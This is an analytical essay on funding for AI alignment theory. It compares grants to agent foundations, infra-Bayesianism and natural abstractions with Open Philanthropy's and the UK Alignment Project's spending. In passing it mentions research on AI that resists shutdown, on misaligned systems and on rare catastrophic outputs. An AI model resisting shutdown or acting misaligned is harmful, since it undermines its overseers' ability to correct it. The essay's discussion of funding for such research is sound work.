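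General support is a more serious problem. If we assume the mixed organisations spent half their money on theory, the broad share falls from 12.2% to 8.5%. But half is a guess, and for PIBBSS or Topos the right figure could easily be a quarter. The strict total is therefore a more reliable count of money for theorists, though it misses theory done inside larger organisations. It seems reasonable to put SFF's true 2025 figure between $2 million and $3 million.

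### Theory's share of the field

Coefficient Giving, SFF, Manifund and the LTFF together gave about $451 million in 2025, according to Manifund's figures. Small funders' spending on theory was 0.4–1.0% of this. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. That grant is eight times the highest estimate of small funders' spending on theory in 2025, and slightly more than SFF's total recommendations that year.

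Theory grants from small funders can look negligible or fairly substantial, depending on the total they are compared with. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The small funders' theory grants that year equalled 3% to 19% of that amount. Transformer, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, evidently used its own strict definition, because Coefficient Giving reports $168 million of commitments that year for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

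Estimates of the number of researchers provide an independent check. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives these figures for full-time researchers in its theoretical agendas:

| Agenda | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Self-modifying ("tiling") agents | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces (the area close to Topos's work) | 1–10 |
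| Heuristic explanations (the Alignment Research Center's work) | 1–10 |
| Corrigibility, two entries | 2–20 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 |
| **Total** | **14–73** |

The true total could be outside this range. The review gives no number for agent foundations in general, and including one would raise the total. It also lists Wentworth and Lorell under both natural abstractions and corrigibility, so counting them once would lower it. Its compilers say they are not specialists in most of these areas, and they spent only about two hours on each entry.

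At $100,000–200,000 per researcher per year, the strict total for 2025 would pay for 9 to 18 people. Small funders could have supported most of the field if it has about 14 theorists, but a quarter at most if it has 73. The higher count includes government and university employees. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, funds work on asymptotic guarantees, which aims to prove that a safety method would succeed given enough resources.

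The review counts three researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda, which fits CORAL's budget well. SFF's $140,000 would pay for about one of them. The review lists the agenda's other funders as ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, so by 2025 it no longer depended only on small funders.

For comparison, the review estimates that more than 500 people work on training models to behave better, most of them at AI companies.

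### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project could easily have given theorists more in one round than the small funders gave them in 2025. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and later grew to £27 million, about $36 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and chose 60 after expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

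The average Alignment Project award was £450,000 (about $600,000), roughly what SFF recommended for the whole Eisenstat Research Program. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

Only some of the projects are theory. The same rule sorts five of them as follows:

| Project | Led by | List |
|---|---|---|
| A general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system | Ben Van Roy | Strict |
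| The economics of incentives and information, applied to controlling AI | Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Strict |
| What data an AI needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences | John Duchi | Broad |
| A training method with more predictable results, to be tested on large models | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Broad |
| Scientist AI, a system designed to be safe from the start | LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit | Neither |

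Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* is the source for Van Roy's and Duchi's projects. Duchi's could well be purely mathematical, and if so, it belongs on the strict list. Bergemann and Morris will model how an AI's behaviour adapts to its user over time. They will also study "memory design", the choice of what an AI should remember or deliberately forget, which a designer can make for an AI but not for a person.

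These five projects are a poor sample of the 60, because the institute picked three of them to illustrate the range of its portfolio and Stanford was publicising its own staff. It is safer to calculate how many theory projects the fund would need to match the small funders. At the average award, three would equal the small funders' strict total for 2025 and eight would exceed their broad total. The fund probably supports at least eight, since its subjects include mathematics, learning theory and economics. This comparison may somewhat overstate the Alignment Project's annual spending, because some of its awards could pay for more than one year of work.

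The two sources of money support rather different kinds of theory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* is about how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. This is closer to Timaeus's research than to Kosoy's, which asks what an ideal learner could guarantee. The Alignment Project also says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates, which favours economists and computer scientists who are new to the problem. A professor at Yale or MIT is more likely to impress its reviewers than an independent theorist with their own research programme, though the *Shallow Review* lists the institute among Kosoy's funders.

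Other large funders have paid for theory. ARIA set aside up to £3.5 million for the first year of the theory strand that supported Kosoy, about as much as the small funders' broad total for 2025. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Texas at Austin a grant for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

The Alignment Project may not remain a regular source of money. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards, it said applications for another round would open that summer. It now says on its website that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

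## What Open Philanthropy's absence does and does not show

Open Philanthropy had far more money than any small funder, yet it seldom spent it directly on infra-Bayesianism or natural abstractions. It is tempting to conclude that it thought little of alignment theory. The argument has three premises:

1. Open Philanthropy made few or no direct grants to these programmes.
2. It knew about them and could have funded them.
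3. It declined because it judged them to be of low value.

Therefore, theory ranks low among its priorities.

The first two premises mostly hold for these two programmes. The third has real support, but that support comes from what Open Philanthropy wrote about this kind of research, and its lack of funding for them adds little. The conclusion is too broad, because Open Philanthropy has funded other kinds of theory, in one case with its largest AI safety grant.

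### How few grants it made

Kosoy's list of five funders for a year of her group's work does not include Open Philanthropy, and the known grants to Wentworth and Lorell all came from the LTFF and SFF. The clearest exception is Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 paper on robust bandits, which Coefficient Giving helped to fund.

A search of Coefficient's public grants database proves very little about its 2026 funding. According to Manifund, the database omits the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together, these three grants are worth about as much as the $240.6 million total for all 75 grants that the database listed for Coefficient's main AI fund that year. Of the omitted money, $170 million was for organisations that do theory.

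The first premise fails for agent foundations as a whole, because Open Philanthropy used to be a major direct funder of MIRI.

| Award to MIRI | Amount | Term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | about $1,326,000 |
| Early 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | about $3,852,000 |

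The 2017 and 2019 awards overlapped, so MIRI received money at a rate of about $2.6 million a year for about a year from February 2019. The 2020 award, MIRI's largest grant to that date, was worth about $3.9 million a year. Both figures are higher than the strict total traced to small funders for all alignment theory in any year from 2023 to 2025.

Some of the money paid for other things. MIRI (2016) said the first grant would support both its agent foundations and machine learning agendas, and the later grants were for general support, including internships and workshops. Still, the four grants total $14.6 million, about seven times the roughly $2 million traced to infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions.

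### Why it funded MIRI

Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Its technical advisers thought that agent foundations had limited potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research, according to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). They also agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) within 20 years. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI the right values and partly because MIRI's research might improve.

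The advisers' second objection depends on transformative AI arriving within 20 years, by 2036. That now looks much more likely, and Coefficient Giving thinks it may happen within the next few years. By the advisers' reasoning, Coefficient Giving should think less of agent foundations now than it did in 2016.

Resolution argues, on the other side, that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, so researchers could get much more of it done in whatever time is left. The AI model that improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound is a small example. But this argument works best for problems already stated precisely, and agent foundations consists largely of looking for the right definitions. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says AI systems don't yet match the best human researchers' judgement about what to work on.

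When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017, it said it had kept the first grant small because it wasn't convinced of MIRI's approach relative to others and had found the technical quality of MIRI's work hard to evaluate.

One outside review did a lot to change this. It assessed logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the reviewer was interested in AI safety, was strongly endorsed by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers, and was generally regarded as outstanding by other machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It then raised its annual support for MIRI to two and a half times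 the earlier level.

So Open Philanthropy would pay for agent foundations if someone it trusted vouched for the work. But it wanted that person to be someone machine learning researchers respected, and such a reference is hard to get for a theorist whose work has little to do with mainstream machine learning. The references that satisfied Habryka when the LTFF funded Kosoy might not have satisfied Open Philanthropy.

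The 2019 grant is weaker evidence than the 2017 grant of what Open Philanthropy's AI staff believed. Open Philanthropy lists Nick Beckstead as the investigator for the 2017 grant, but a "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" for the 2019 one.

### What it knew about the two programmes

By 2025 Open Philanthropy knew of both researchers. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, links to Kosoy's account of the learning-theoretic agenda as an example of writing that explains and defends a research programme, and to Wentworth as a critic of other programmes. Some staff knew of them much earlier, since Asya Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the LTFF, which was funding both.

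Open Philanthropy also had the money. It expected to spend about $40 million on its 2025 call for technical proposals, and could have spent substantially more if the applications were good enough. It is less clear whether it had the time and expertise to assess these programmes, and that question matters more for the third premise.

### What the 2025 call said about theory

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, starred eight favourites, and marked three with a dagger to show that proposals would face a high bar. It says the selection was biased towards areas the evaluators knew and should not be read as a list of the objectively most important research. Four of the areas had obvious room for theory.

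| Research area | Mark | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Star | Using a model's internals to estimate how often it would do something very harmful |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | None | Why training leads networks to some behaviours and not others |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Dagger | Arguments about risks and research agendas, and foundational work on agency |
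| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | Entirely new research agendas |

Kosoy's and Wentworth's work fits best under foundational research on agency. Open Philanthropy's examples of this research included how to identify agents, which kinds of superintelligent mind would be stable when they reflect on themselves, and whether an AI represents its goals separately from its beliefs. Kosoy works directly on how to identify agents.

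Open Philanthropy wrote that this topic had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It also said that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones, and encouraged applicants with another option to take it.

This is the best evidence for the third premise, and it's fairly strong. Open Philanthropy had considered this kind of research and expected most of it to get nowhere. But it also called the topic promising in the abstract, so it doubted that researchers would make progress, not that progress would be valuable. It also wasn't sure it could recognise a good proposal, so it couldn't be very sure that there were none.

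The guide also says that Open Philanthropy thought it more sensible, wherever possible, to answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments than with mathematics. It made an exception for questions that experiments can't settle, such as those that require searching every possible input. It expected theory to become more necessary as AI systems grew more capable, because there would be more inputs to search and less reason to trust the systems' answers.

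Open Philanthropy's call required theorists working on inductive biases to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic settings and to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims. It would be hard for Kosoy and Pathak's theorems to pass that test because they concern learners that nobody has trained. For research on agency, Open Philanthropy preferred but did not require a connection to experiments, though the call as a whole required insights that could plausibly transfer to language models.

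Its priorities weren't fixed. When staff shared the guide on the Alignment Forum, where many theorists post, they asked readers for feedback on them.

### Other explanations for the missing grants

Open Philanthropy's abstention is not strong evidence that these programmes have low value, because there are at least six other plausible reasons for it. Some of these fit the record better than others.

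We would expect a funder with **too few grantmakers** to reject good projects in many fields and to say so. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint and that it expects to keep rejecting good proposals. A staff shortage explains why some worthwhile theorists would go without funding. It doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy sought proposals in eight other areas and steered applicants away from agency, because its choice of where to spend scarce staff time reflects its priorities.

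Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have had a strict minimum grant size, which counts against the explanation that these grants were too small to handle. It gave Gavin Leech $5,000 for a survey of AI safety research. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records $75,000 for a contest on the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI that won't resist being switched off. That grant was for conceptual work and was smaller than either of Kosoy's from the LTFF. The 2025 call mostly offered $50,000 to $5 million, which would have covered a year at CORAL. Open Philanthropy could clearly make small grants, though they may still have been a poor use of a grantmaker's time.

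Perhaps the theorists never applied, but outsiders can't test this properly without a list of the people Open Philanthropy turned down. It usually found grantees through its own research, so a missing application wouldn't have ruled anyone out. In 2025 it did invite applications, but a theorist who read the guide had good reason not to apply. If Kosoy or Wentworth stayed away because of the dagger, the missing application would be a result of Open Philanthropy's low expectations, not a separate explanation for its absence.

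If Open Philanthropy was leaving theoretical work to the LTFF and SFF, we would expect it to have funded them and stepped in when they weakened. It did fund the LTFF, and Claire Zabel said this was partly to guard against Open Philanthropy's own blind spots. But no one at Open Philanthropy seems to have said that the LTFF was responsible for theory in particular. As the LTFF shrank after 2022, Coefficient, as Open Philanthropy is now called, became one of the learning-theoretic agenda's funders. That fits this explanation, although SFF replaced much more of the lost funding.

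**Reluctance to be the only funder** is a weak explanation. Kosoy and Wentworth already had other funders, so Open Philanthropy could have supported them without becoming their sole funder. If it once had a rule against being a sole funder, it has dropped that rule for at least one theory organisation, since Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder.

Concern for Open Philanthropy's reputation may have counted against particular people, but there's little sign that it counted against the mathematics. A funder with this concern would keep controversial researchers at a distance and let intermediaries pay them. Open Philanthropy did want more distance from the LTFF in 2023, partly for reputational reasons. But it had also published long accounts of its grants to MIRI, and it linked to Kosoy and Wentworth in its own guide. Moskovitz's $1 million for Dovetail doesn't look like an attempt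 to hide his support either, because SFF publishes how much he gave.

A shortage of people to fund may also have played a part. In 2020 Habryka, who was much more sympathetic to this work than Open Philanthropy, struggled to find technical alignment researchers he wanted to support. Open Philanthropy would have struggled too, even if it had shared his tastes.

Lack of expertise is the explanation with the most direct support. Open Philanthropy mentioned its difficulty in judging this research in 2016, 2017 and 2025. Lack of expertise and doubts about tractability together account for most of the record, but they are hard to separate because someone who can't follow a field will have trouble seeing whether it is making progress.

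### The theory it did fund

Several of Open Philanthropy's choices suggest that it does not dislike theory in general. It gave the University of Texas at Austin a grant for work on AI safety and computational complexity. One of its eight starred areas, estimating rare misbehaviour, was also among its favourites for people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

That area builds on research by Wu and Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A tester who samples inputs at random would need about 3 billion for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. Wu and Hilton ask whether someone could instead estimate the probability from the model's internal activity. Open Philanthropy particularly liked settings where the event is common enough for random sampling to work too, because researchers can then compare their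 estimate with the right answer.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving disclosed an initial $10 million grant for Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal that July. His Mathematical AI Safety Institute is meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The grant is about five times the total funding traced to infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation, while the LTFF took a median of 29 days to decide on an application in its busiest period.

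Tsimerman's case for the institute sounds a lot like the case for agent foundations. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working without them. But he wants to start from trained networks and use the "pile of numbers" inside them to find out what they have learned. Hemmadi's (2026) launch report, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, describes a plan to develop precise, reusable methods for measuring AI's risks.

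MAISI and ARC are also organising a winter school at SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, on estimating what neural networks will do. One of the organisers, MAISI's Andrew Critch, also sits on the two-person board of the company that runs SFF's grant process. So Coefficient is backing some of the same people as the small funders, but for work on a different subject.

Resolution is the largest case. It argues that AI companies' mostly empirical methods can't give enough confidence in advance that a superintelligent system will be safe, and that theory could give more. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its listed areas of interest include agent foundations (under game theory), learning theory and work like ARC's.

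If Resolution spent just 5% of the grant's guaranteed $108 million on agent foundations, that would be $5.4 million, well over twice what the two programmes are known to have received. But Resolution expects to begin with only some of the areas on its list, depending on which research directors it hires. It also expects to apply ideas from agent foundations to existing language models, so it might not fund Kosoy's approach.

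### Which kinds of theory

Theory versus experiment describes the dividing line poorly. In the 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy applied the same warning about "intellectual appeal" to an engineering topic, the design of more transparent language models. It also starred an area that suits theorists.

| Work | Mainly theory? | About trained networks? | Open Philanthropy's or Coefficient's response |
|---|---|---|---|
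| Estimating rare misbehaviour | Partly | Yes | Starred in 2025 |
| Inductive biases | Yes | Yes | Listed in 2025 without a mark |
| More transparent architectures | No | Yes | High bar in 2025 |
| Foundational research on agency | Yes | No | High bar in 2025 |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Yes | No | Funded from 2016, with reservations |
| MAISI | Yes | Yes | $10 million in 2026 |
| Resolution | Partly | Mostly | $160 million in 2026 |
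| Kosoy and Pathak's robust bandits | Yes | No | Helped to fund by 2026 |

The second question predicts the responses better than the first. Open Philanthropy has been more interested in theory about the systems companies train than in theory about ideal agents. There are exceptions in both directions, and the one for transparent architectures suggests that Open Philanthropy also cared about a topic's record of progress.

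Another possible explanation is that Open Philanthropy funds theorists with conventional reputations. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, Resolution's Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and in 2017 it took an eminent machine learning researcher to raise Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI. Wentworth and Kosoy built their reputations mostly among other alignment researchers.

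These readings are hard to tell apart because the best-funded theorists both study networks and have the credentials. Timaeus was a new group with a theory about trained networks when Open Philanthropy funded it in 2025, which favours the first reading. But it is only a partial test because it also had credentials through its head of research, Daniel Murfet, who had left a tenured post in pure mathematics. A better test would be whether Coefficient would fund a famous mathematician who asked for money to work on ideal agents.

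Open Philanthropy's decisions about what not to fund in 2022 are a poor guide to what it would decline now. In early 2025 it set a high bar for new agendas to align superintelligence and complained of a lack of clear progress. About 15 months later, under its new name, Coefficient, it made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, an organisation with roughly that aim. Resolution may simply have cleared the bar, but Coefficient had also changed its mind about how soon powerful AI might arrive and how fast it should give money away.

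### When small funders should do this job

A large funder that valued theory might still reasonably leave small grants to others. Coefficient expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, and Manifund counts 43 grantmakers on Coefficient's AI-focused teams. That is about $23 million per grantmaker, or roughly $500,000 per working week.

Suppose a grantmaker spends a week assessing a theorist who needs $100,000, and could have used that week to grant $500,000 elsewhere. If time is scarce and money isn't, the theorist's work would have to be about five times as valuable per dollar as the other grants to justify the week. If the assessment takes only a day, the work would have to be about as valuable per dollar as the other grants. A specialist who has followed the theorist for years might need only an hour.

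Leaving such grants to small funders is efficient when they know things the large funder would have to learn, they have enough money, and someone can take over the projects that outgrow them. Manifund reports a case where all this worked. In October 2023 Joel Becker gave Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, $7,200 for five weeks of work. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from larger funders.

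Theorists of ideal agents have had much more trouble with the last step. Wentworth received his first LTFF grant in 2019 and was still relying on small funders in 2025. If a large funder looks for results on real networks, a better theorem about natural latents won't much help him get a larger grant. Small funders were supposed to provide only the seed money for this kind of work but had to provide most of the later money too.

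A shortage of staff time is a good reason for not assessing theorists one at a time, but a weak one for not paying somebody else to do it. A Coefficient grantmaker who spent four weeks on a $5 million grant to a specialised theory fund would move $1.25 million a week, well above the average. Open Philanthropy partly did this by supporting the LTFF until 2023, and Moskovitz's money for SFF and Resolution's small regranting budget partly do it now. In between, the LTFF shrank and, on the known figures, theorists received very little funding in 2024. If there was neglect, it most likely happened in that period.

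How much harm Open Philanthropy's absence did depends on how much good work went unfunded. SFF's evaluators saw little use for extra money among the established theorists who applied in 2025, so those theorists weren't in desperate need. But that assessment leaves out people who never became theorists because the field offered them only six months' pay at a time. Kosoy has long complained of a shortage of competent researchers, which years of unstable funding would tend to cause.

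### What other donors learn from the silence

Open Philanthropy knew that other donors were paying attention to its decisions. It explained its 2016 grant to MIRI at unusual length because it expected "substantial interest" in a frank assessment.

The better Open Philanthropy can judge work in a field, the more a donor should infer when it doesn't fund a project there. Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 50% chance of being good, and Open Philanthropy funds 80% of the good projects in that field and 10% of the bad ones. If it doesn't fund this project, the chance that the project is good falls to about 18%. If Open Philanthropy can't tell good projects from bad and funds 10% of each, the chance stays at 50%.

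Open Philanthropy said explicitly that it might be in the second position on agency research. A donor who understands the mathematics should therefore mostly ignore its abstention. A donor who doesn't has a harder choice, because the doubts about the work's tractability are still some reason not to fund it.

Open Philanthropy's absence is more misleading when other donors copy it. If a second donor passes only because Open Philanthropy did, and a third treats this as two independent judgements of the more reliable kind, the third donor's estimate drops to about 5%. Mowshowitz warns about such cascades and advises people to give where they have local knowledge. He expects that the best easily understood opportunities have already been funded, so whatever remains is suspect unless the donor knows why others passed it over. If the others didn't know about it, he thinks it is a great opportunity.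 The same seems true of work they couldn't assess.

He also objects to donors who insist on being a funder of last resort, giving only when a project would otherwise collapse. Organisations then gain by leaving their most important work unfunded. A theorist could also go months without funding if a small funder waits for Coefficient while Coefficient assumes the small funder will pay.

The 2026 grants could mislead donors in the opposite direction. Agent foundations may get little of the $160 million for Resolution, but someone who hears about the money might decide that theory no longer needs help. Resolution says it will make the case to funders for smaller organisations, but admits that it may be recruiting the experienced researchers those organisations need. It doesn't currently plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring, so someone in Wentworth's position in 2019, when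 the LTFF gave him $30,000, would still have to find a small funder.
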